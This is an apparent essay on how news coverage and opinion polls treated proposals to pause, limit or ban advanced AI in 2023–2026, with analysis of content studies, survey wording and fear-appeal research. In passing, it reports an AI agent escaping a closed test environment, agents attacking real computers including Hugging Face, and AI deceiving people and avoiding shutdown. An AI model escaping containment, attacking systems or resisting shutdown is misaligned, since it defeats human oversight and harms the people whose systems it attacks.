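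Another report from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), gave much of its space to countries that want more AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. These requests seem to conflict with restraint, but a wide agreement could depend on granting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered members access to peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb.

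### OpenAI's proposed limits

The same day, 23 November, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a proposal by Jakub Pachocki that companies agree on limits measured partly by perplexity. Bloomberg's version ran as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* pieces (words or parts of words), it is

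exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50 percent has a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would forbid scores below some number.

Companies could compare such a number more easily than the "pace" of their research. But developers can make a model better at hacking or planning after its initial training without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone might miss those improvements.

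A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and those limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) explained both principles in the Next Web article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, then pointed out that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kahn and WIRED had found the same gaps in the 2023 letter.

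Constantin's headline is carefully worded. Altman and Brockman would let AI become smarter than people, but only by an agreed amount. The subheading, which says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, is easier to misread as support for the 2025 prohibition. In the same post, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, his commentary on the post (Downes, 2026). He was right that the proposal contained no number. But Constantin also reported OpenAI's statement that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".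 Pausing work is more than a gesture, although only OpenAI can say how far the pause set it back.

Anthropic also accepted a delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh credited Reuters with noticing that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted Congress to require. A company that could wait longer only if its competitors had to wait too would do the same, though critics could call the difference hypocrisy.

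Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke on the same day as Altman and Amodei. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he urged countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) led with the warning and the need for guardrails. Two days later, The Week asked a more practical question in its headline, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). Reporters rarely asked this kind of question in 2023.

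By early December, a reader had to keep several quite different things apart.

| | Role of the US and China | Limit on development | Who checks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both agreed | None | Nobody | Talks due by November |
| Paris Call | Neither signed | None | National authorities and outside evaluators | None |
| Guterres's framework | Both invited, with all UN members | Left open | Independent overseers | Within a year |
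| Altman and Brockman's limits | Left open | Ceiling on ability, not yet set | Left open | None |
| Amodei's global pause | Both required | A halt | Required, method left open | None |

### One post, several headlines

On Sunday 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him at length. He called the chances "very low", especially of keeping a pause in place for long, and added, "but we should try".

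Headlines variously presented Amodei's post as support for a pause, a condition for one or opposition to one. Fox Business's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) put his support first. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), emphasized the condition, and AsiaOne (2026) used the same headline. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026) presented the post as opposition, but its wording makes little sense because a pause that China joined would not be unilateral. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) presented the post as a call for coordination.

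None of these headlines included the low odds. International Business Times put them in its subheading, together with "we should try". A pause can be worth trying for even if it is unlikely. In the invented example used earlier for a treaty, the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a lasting pause would halve it. Even a 2 percent chance of getting such a pause would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 8 million lives on average.

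AsiaOne's summary says that Amodei gave very low chances of "China joining a global AI pause", which makes China seem like the only obstacle. He had been talking about the whole arrangement, which could also fail if the United States refused to join, if inspectors could not verify it, or if it collapsed after a year.

The post is also in tension with the essay Amodei had published six days earlier, which rejected a pause as both undesirable and infeasible. He still thought a pause nearly infeasible, but either he had changed his mind about whether it was desirable, or the essay had rejected only a pause without China. A headline saying he "backs" a pause is accurate for December but would have been wrong in November.

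Amodei thought a "global slowdown" achieved by several means was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) would slow China enough to make that feasible. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to slow AI a little on its own, because it would see AI as a political threat, as it had seen China's technology industry. The two sides might also negotiate narrow restraints, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

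The Express Tribune's subheading summed up Amodei's plan as "democracies and China impose development curbs". That sounds like cooperation, but democracies would impose several of the curbs on China. EconoTimes was clearer, listing national regulation and chip export controls among his preferred measures. An advantage of the plan is that much of it doesn't need Beijing's consent.

### What Beijing said

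Beijing responded on 8 December, two days after Amodei's post. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) reported that China had called for global regulation of AI to ensure its safe use. The headline is carefully worded, because supporting a framework does not commit China to a pause. A framework could consist of testing standards and incident reports while companies in both countries went on training larger models.

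The common claim that China will not take part is therefore only partly right. Beijing has been willing to discuss the danger. It has taken part in talks, agreed to an incident channel and asked for global rules. At the September summit, according to the Manila Times report, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. But China did not sign the Paris Call, and none of these statements commits it to stop or slow AI development.

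China's objections also depend on what it is asked to accept. The plan that Beijing called a Cold War script in September included export controls against China, so that rejection is weak evidence of how China would answer an offer that bound both countries equally.

China's support for a global framework is still weak evidence that it would accept such an offer, because a government can praise global rules without giving anything up until someone proposes to inspect its data centres. The United States has not agreed to inspections either. Reporters have good reason to question whether China would let inspectors in, and they should ask the White House the same question about the United States.

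## What content studies have measured

Content analysis can show how often journalists present a pause or a treaty as achievable, which hand-picked articles can't. Researchers collect many articles by a fixed rule, answer the same questions about each one and count the answers. Several teams have done this for AI news, but they have mostly measured tone and mentions of dangers and races, with little attention to remedies.

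### How often the danger appears

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023.

The researchers used "frame" in a narrower sense than Entman's. A semantic frame is a type of situation with roles for people and things to fill. For example, the verb "warn" evokes a frame called Warning, with a speaker and a topic. Software found 420,155 such frames in 49,120 sentences that mention AI, and the researchers picked out the ones about danger.

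After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the sites' monthly average of AI articles rose from 132 to 842. (The paper's abstract calls the increase in volume tenfold, but these figures make it a little over sixfold.) Multiplying share by volume gives about 50 articles a month with a danger frame before the release and about 377 after it. An ordinary reader could therefore have come across more than seven times as many of these articles, although someone who read only AI news would have noticed only a small change in how common they were.

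Two coders also read 400 of the danger sentences. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 64 percent of those from after, while the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. The share of vague threats, which named no particular harm, roughly doubled to about three in ten. Readers who don't know what might go wrong can't judge whether a remedy such as inspections would prevent it.

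The period includes the first two months after the pause letter. The letter probably accounts for some of the warnings, but the researchers did not separate its effect. Most of the new coverage of danger was probably not about superintelligence. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the shift to specific misuses such as fraud. Some misuses, such as students cheating, can be addressed without a treaty with China. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people) stayed at about 1.9 percent.

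*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles that each reported at least one harm from AI. The articles came from 105 news sites in six countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the harms and assigned them to seven categories. These are the results for three of them. An article could count in more than one category.

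| Country | Articles | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Safety failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% |

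The last column includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also AI that is merely unreliable or hard to understand. Loss of control was therefore a minority subject even among articles about harm, at least until late 2024. The figures for the smaller countries are also unreliable, because the Jerusalem Post supplied 71 percent of the Israeli articles and the Daily Maverick 72 percent of the South African ones. A difference between the two countries may be a difference between two newsrooms.

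Allaham and colleagues noticed that, in the American articles under this heading, left-leaning sites tended to write about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning sites wrote more about mass harm and extinction. By September 2026, NewsBusters, one of those right-leaning sites, was mocking other outlets for taking extinction seriously.

### Races and cooperation

Allaham and colleagues had one subcategory for harm from an AI race, in which companies or countries release unsafe systems because they are competing, and another for governments that fail to keep up. But they published results only for the broad categories, and both subcategories fall under social, economic and environmental harm. An article about a reckless race with China therefore counts the same as one about a data centre's electricity use. Because GPT-4o worked from the subcategories, someone with the data might be able to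 separate them with fairly little effort.

In an earlier study, Imbrie and colleagues found 125,567 articles mentioning AI in American news sources from 2012 to 2020, and 1,702 uses of the competition frame. They searched for "AI" within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik" and "battle". The search also picked up rivalry between companies and competition for skilled staff. More than a fifth of the uses (380) came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases.

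The researchers checked 250 articles in which their search had found no frame and judged that six contained one. If that rate held for the rest, the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The estimate is rough because the check was small, but even doubling the count would leave the race a minor subject in AI news of that period.

In the same count, the "killer robots" frame was almost as common as the competition frame in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was seeking a ban on autonomous weapons. By 2020, the "killer robots" frame appeared in 0.2 percent of AI articles and the competition frame in 1.3 percent. The timing suggests that a campaign for a ban can compete with the race for news coverage, though not necessarily for long.

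*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) comes closer to measuring cooperation. It covers 8,924 AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language newspapers and news sites in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to a few keywords. "Skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were more typical of North American articles than of those from the other regions, while "collaboration" and "cooperation" were less typical.

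"Collaboration" and "competitiveness" were both less typical of North American articles, so the result doesn't show that their journalists preferred racing to cooperating. It also doesn't show that North American readers learn about the danger but not about acting together. "Collaboration" could also mean a hospital working with a software company, and nobody checked how often the word referred to rivals restraining themselves.

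Piper and Pearman think North American AI coverage is more cautionary mostly because the region's press is more negative in general. They estimated that 33.1 percent of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of 1,000 articles from the region on other subjects. In the other regions, the figures were about 13 to 15 percent for AI and 15 to 25 percent for other subjects. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, but adjusting for tone reduced the gap to 5.0 points.

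The adjustment for tone may go too far, because a story that urges caution will usually sound negative, so removing the effect of tone also removes some of the caution. The prompts printed in the paper are also about how each story represents AI, which is an odd question for articles on other subjects. The North American press may well be gloomy, but this is weaker evidence of that than it appears from the figures.

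### What inevitability leaves open

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability" in all three newspapers. Journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain.

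This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding fatalism in the coverage, but "open-ended" is an important qualification. Someone can believe that AI will change every workplace and also that governments could forbid superintelligence. The Washington Post's reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book came close to conflating these two questions. The newspapers also described struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens, which suggests that they didn't treat the outcome as settled.

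Magalhães's criticism is harsher than the finding requires. He said that journalists had "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" and should arguably have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". This is a judgement about what newspapers ought to print, though it may be good advice. The finding also shows only that a theme recurs, not how many articles contain it.

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" from 1,682 headlines in ten European and American newspapers. The index measures the unease a headline conveys by presenting AI as opaque, autonomous and independent of humans. It rose after ChatGPT's release. Headlines that present AI this way leave out the people who build it and could stop, though the article underneath may mention them.

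By contrast, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious in tone and emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. This is mostly responsible journalism, but a newspaper that avoids speculation will have little occasion to explain a treaty against superintelligence, which was still speculative.

### The remedy that nobody counted

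None of these studies records whether a reader could learn of a way out of the race from the coverage. The table shows how the researchers would probably classify this invented sentence, based on their methods: "Scientists warned on Monday that the AI arms race could end in disaster, and called for a treaty to ban AI that surpasses humans."

| Study | Probable classification | What would be lost |
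|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | A warning | The treaty |
| Allaham and colleagues | Social, economic and environmental harm | The race and the treaty |
| Imbrie and colleagues | Competition, and also "killer robots" because "ban" is close to "AI" | The treaty |
| Piper and Pearman | Keywords such as "caution" and perhaps "cooperation" | Whether cooperation looks possible |

Freie Universität Berlin (2026) describes a study by Bárbara Mota that used topic modelling, which groups articles by the words they have in common, on 6,829 articles from twelve newspapers. The method is a sensible way to compare how the global North and South write about AI governance, but it would not reliably separate an article calling a treaty essential from one calling it absurd, because the two would use many of the same words.

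*The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviews 55 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2020 and March 2025. It doesn't describe any of them as examining the 2023 pause letter or coding whether a pause, treaty or ban is feasible. Such a study could still exist, since Sanguinetti left out books and conference papers and searched only in English. A related study, *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026), covers Spanish news about the European Union's AI law. But the EU has already adopted that law, so reporters no longer have to ask whether it could be adopted.

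### The nuclear freeze

Researchers have studied news coverage of a proposal for restraint in an earlier arms race. In the early 1980s, American campaigners for a nuclear freeze wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. The idea was popular, and in June 1982 as many as a million people marched for disarmament in New York. The Reagan administration opposed the freeze, and it never became a treaty.

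Entman and Rojecki (1993), in *Freezing out the public*, used the nuclear freeze movement to study how a government can keep a policy that a stable majority opposes. They concluded that the way political leaders and journalists framed the movement helped keep the public quiet, and even supportive. This is Entman's point about omission on a larger scale, since people can favour a remedy and still do little about it if the news gives them no reason to think their support matters. A single case can only suggest how this happens, and it can't show that the freeze would have succeeded with better coverage.

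The dissertation *Arms control movements and the media* compares coverage of the nuclear freeze movement from 1981 to 1984 with coverage of the movement to ban nuclear tests from 1957 to 1963. Rojecki (1999) examines the same two movements in *Silencing the Opposition*. The comparison is useful because only the test-ban movement ended with a treaty, and that treaty was partial. One of the dissertation's questions is how far the media keep a space for opposition that is independent of elites.

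The same question applies to AI. Scientists and campaigners asked for restraint in 2023, and the heads of the leading companies asked for a milder version in 2026. If journalists explained the second request more fully, they may have been deferring to powerful people. They may also have done so because Amodei had given them more to explain and AI agents had by then attacked real computers.

The nuclear comparison fails in several ways. Nobody doubted in 1982 that hydrogen bombs worked, but Newport and others deny that anyone can build a superintelligence, so a journalist can dismiss a pause or treaty by arguing that the danger isn't real. The freeze would have bound two governments that owned the weapons and had roughly comparable arsenals, whereas an AI treaty would have to bind private companies and would make the United States give up its lead. Those companies are also important sources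 for reporters. Sanguinetti found that many studies describe AI news as dominated by economic subjects and industry voices. Freeze campaigners also never had the head of a missile manufacturer publicly agree that production should slow down.

### Designing the missing study

A study of how journalists present AI restraint would need two random samples of articles published from March 2023 to December 2026. The first would cover articles that mention a pause, treaty, ban or slowdown. The second would cover articles about the AI race or catastrophic danger, whether or not they mention any of these measures. Without the second sample, the researchers would miss every article about the race or the danger that mentions none of them.

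A full study should draw its articles from a news archive that includes subscription newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that require a subscription, and Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 percent of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls. The study would also need Chinese newspapers and coders who read Chinese, because English-language articles would show little about what people read in China.

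A simple random sample would come mostly from a few busy weeks, such as those in September 2026. A better design would draw 400 articles from each major episode and 400 from quiet periods, then weight the results by how much was published in each. With 400 articles, the margin of error for a percentage is at most about 5 points, because 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) is 0.049. Two episodes would need to differ by about 7 points for the difference to stand out from chance.

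A study also needs a rule for handling reprints. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, which makes sense for studying language, but an agency story in 50 newspapers reaches more people than a story in one. Researchers could code the text once, record how many outlets ran it, and code each headline separately, since editors gave the same AFP story quite different headlines in October 2025.

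Two coders would then read every article independently, with the outlet's name hidden. They would answer the five questions from the first section, classify the article's main reading as achievable, naive or gesture, and mark whether it treats the danger as credible. They would record whether the article describes a path to adoption, regardless of whether they believe in it.

The coders should have different views of AI. In the study by Ryazanov and colleagues, one coder with a background in computer science and another with a background in social science judged how human the language in each sentence made AI seem. They agreed on only 65 percent of the sentences from before ChatGPT and 59.5 percent of those from after it. Such disagreement is inconvenient but useful, since a shared bias might lead two supporters of a ban to agree on every article.

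Raw agreement is also misleading, because coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Here are invented results for 100 articles:

| | Coder B: naive | Coder B: gesture | Coder B: achievable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: naive | 42 | 5 | 3 | 50 |
| Coder A: gesture | 5 | 23 | 2 | 30 |
| Coder A: achievable | 3 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on 42 + 23 + 15 = 80 articles, or 0.80. If each had used the labels equally often but at random, they would have agreed on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

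κ = (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.42 / 0.62 ≈ 0.68

Many researchers would accept 0.68 for tentative conclusions but want about 0.80 for firm ones. Half of the 20 disagreements in the table are between "naive" and "gesture", so the coders need a clearer rule for articles that mock both a proposal and its signatories.

Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If both coders labeled 90 percent of the articles "naive" and split the rest evenly between the other two labels, chance alone would produce 81.5 percent agreement, so an observed agreement of 80 percent would be slightly below chance.

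Once two people can apply the coding rules consistently, an AI model could code many thousands more articles. Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o against 300 hand-classified harms. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.76 to 1.00 across categories. Newer models would probably do better, but researchers would still have to check each label separately, because if only 5 percent of articles presented a treaty as achievable, a model could miss half of them and still be right about more than 97 percent of the sample.

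## What readers concluded: polls and experiments

Researchers can't tell from article counts what readers concluded, so they have to ask them. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023, but most of the questions are about how worried people are or what they want the government to do. To identify fatalists, a pollster would also need to ask what people expect to happen and whether they think anyone can change it.

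| What a poll can measure | Example question | A fatalist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Could AI end human life? | Yes |
| Support | Should AI companies pause? | Yes or no |
| Expectation | Will governments make them pause? | No |
| Efficacy | Could people like you help to bring a pause about? | No |

Someone can badly want a treaty and still think it hopeless, so despair may be widespread even when support for a pause is high. Fear can also be widespread without any despair.

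### The pause polls of 2023

On 3 April 2023, five days after the Future of Life Institute released its letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those asked, 41 percent strongly supported a pause, 28 percent moderately supported one, 13 percent were opposed and 18 percent were unsure. The question opened with a statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and it included no argument against one.

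YouGov then tested whether this introduction had influenced the answers. Between 7 and 11 April, it randomly showed each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question.

| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| First poll, signatories' warning only | 69% | 13% |
| Second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Second poll, signatories' warning only | 61% | 19% |
| Second poll, warning and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

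YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 7 points.

Support on the identically worded question fell 8 points in about a week, more than any difference between the versions. The cause is unclear because the letter was no longer fresh news by then, and YouGov had also changed the preceding questions and polled citizens instead of all adults.

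In both polls, 46 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Support for a pause was well above that, so some supporters must have had other reasons. Fear of extinction was also not pressing for most people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April and estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. It also found slightly less support for a pause than YouGov had, and suggested that its more neutral wording might be the reason.

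### After the September warnings

Three pollsters published surveys within a month of Amodei's essay on pacing. The earliest was CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September 2026. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the poll's headline finding was that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The options did not mention other countries, so people could not say that they wanted America to slow down only if China did too, a condition central to the political argument.

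*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Of those surveyed, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

People had similar opinions before the September coverage, so the coverage may not explain these results. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent of respondents held that view. The two surveys are hard to compare because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the September survey chose an answer. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 75 percent. A survey for The Economist, described in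 TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, put the figure at 71 percent. Differences of this size between pollsters could hide any effect of a month's news.

Quinnipiac's own series is better evidence because the pollster stayed the same. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share had reached 55 percent by March 2026. It was 53 percent in September, so the rise came before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before company leaders asked for a slower pace. The September coverage may still have changed views on extinction or a slowdown, which this question doesn't measure.

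### How sponsors and wording affect the answer

The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its October 2025 call for a prohibition. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Sixty-four percent opposed developing "superhuman AI" before someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, including 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it.

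Hardin reported that Tegmark summarised the poll in the press release as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5 percent who wanted companies to develop superintelligence as quickly as possible, so his figure includes about 11 percent who would let companies develop it through normal business processes and another 16 percent with mixed views. The 64 percent figure is a fairer measure of support for what the institute was asking for.

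The questionnaire described both the promised benefits and the risks. But it also told people that many researchers believed AI could go from expert-level to superhuman "within months or even weeks". Someone who accepted that would have more reason to want a halt.

Other campaigners asked questions that were easier to agree with. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave nuclear and biological weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, and 17 percent said no even though almost any technology could be used dangerously.

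A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, also found 86 percent support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The polls covered different remedies, but the similar results make it less likely that the institute invented public enthusiasm for safety rules.

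Small changes in how pollsters describe extinction may also affect the results. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". When YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, 46 percent were concerned in 2023 and 37 percent in March 2025, though the share had risen again in a later poll. Some of the gap must reflect the events of 2026, but a potential threat to survival is also a much weaker claim than the end of the human race.

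*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that voters can favor caution even when a question mentions China. It is weaker evidence that they support a pause, because a company can be careful and still train larger models. Fox also didn't ask a comparison group the same question without China, so the poll can't show how much the race framing changed answers.

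### Wanting a halt and expecting none

The institute's 2025 poll asked what people expected as well as what they wanted. Sixty-seven percent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23 percent expected something to prevent it. The second group included people who thought the technology would fall short, so fewer than 23 percent expected governments to prevent it.

If 64 percent wanted a ban or a halt until AI was safe and 67 percent expected development, at least 31 percent must have held both views, since the two shares add up to 131 percent. The overlap could be as high as 64 percent.

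The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that about half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. Some of those who wanted companies to prove superhuman AI safe before building it may also have expected them to do so.

| Knowledge score | Want a ban or a halt until safe | Expect superhuman AI | Expect something to prevent it |
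|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 77% | 15% |
| Moderate | 64% | 66% | 24% |
| Low | 49% | 54% | 31% |

The highest scorers were the most likely to want a halt but the least likely to expect one. This might reflect fatalism from reading the news, but the score is a poor measure of neutral knowledge. People earned points for correctly saying that AI could already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and someone who already feared AI would be more likely to say so. The high scorers were also better educated and richer, so they differed in more than how much they had read about AI.

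People can be pessimistic without being fatalistic, as when a candidate expects to lose an election but still campaigns. To measure fatalism, a pollster would need to ask whether anyone could change the outcome. The closest question here, from Fox News, was about whether the federal government can properly regulate AI. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports that 39 percent of voters were confident it could in 2023 and 36 percent in January 2026. The low confidence at both dates is a more reliable finding than the growing doubt RealClearPolling describes, because two polls of about a thousand people could easily differ by three points by chance.

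The September polls had similar results. Labow reported that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust of the people who would have to carry out a remedy could lead to fatalism, or just as easily to anger. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quoted Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who complained that politicians were letting companies "do whatever they want". Her complaint makes sense only if politicians could restrain the companies.

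Journalists sometimes describe the public as more resigned than their evidence shows. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reported that people saw AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", citing an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent expected to use AI tools more in future. In April 2026, King's College London similarly found that 48 percent of 2,000 people in Britain would rather avoid AI-based technologies, yet 43 percent expected to use AI. These figures are about people's own use of AI, not whether anyone can stop superintelligence.

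Pollsters have also asked about the race itself. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead in AI and whether the United States or China was more advanced. Respondents who think both countries should stop can answer these questions without revealing that view.

### Concern without priority

The most striking sign of possible fatalism comes from a poll in The Argument, the magazine whose reviewer had wanted a ban on superintelligence but doubted it would come. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two.

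Fatalism could explain this, since voters who think nobody can fix a problem have little reason to ask a politician to fix it. There are at least three other explanations. Voters may expect extinction to be far off. They may have answered "likely" without believing it as they believe their rent will go up. Or they may care about AI but care more about two other things. Jain's headline presented the result as indifference, but the poll can't distinguish indifference from fatalism. A follow-up question asking those voters why they left AI out would have been more useful than a larger sample.

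### Threat and efficacy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when fear leads to action. According to the model, people who see a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.

If a threat seems serious, fear makes people look for a remedy. They consider whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them. The model is called "parallel" because a person may be dealing with the danger and the fear at once.

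Most of the early applications were in health. Someone who learns that smoking causes cancer can quit, though it may be hard. No one can bring about an AI treaty alone, so the important belief for AI is probably that voters, officials and companies can achieve a remedy together. A story that explains inspections gives readers reason to think a treaty could work, and one that names a bill and the date of the vote also gives them a way to act.

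A supporter of a ban could also misuse the model by accusing every critic of denying the danger out of fear. Newport, for example, rejects the idea of superintelligence because he thinks nobody knows how to build it, and speculating about his emotions doesn't address that argument.

Evidence for the model is mixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61 percent of those who did not. Messages that told people what they could do worked better, as Witte would expect, but the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired. If AI news works the same way, leaving the remedy out of a frightening story may more often weaken its effect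 than make readers despair.

### Lessons from climate news

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because no person or country can solve it alone. Hart and Feldman (2014), in *Threat Without Efficacy?*, found that American network news usually discussed the effects of climate change and the actions against it in separate broadcasts. In a later experiment, they found that messages about effective political action made people more hopeful, and that more hopeful people were more willing to take part in politics.

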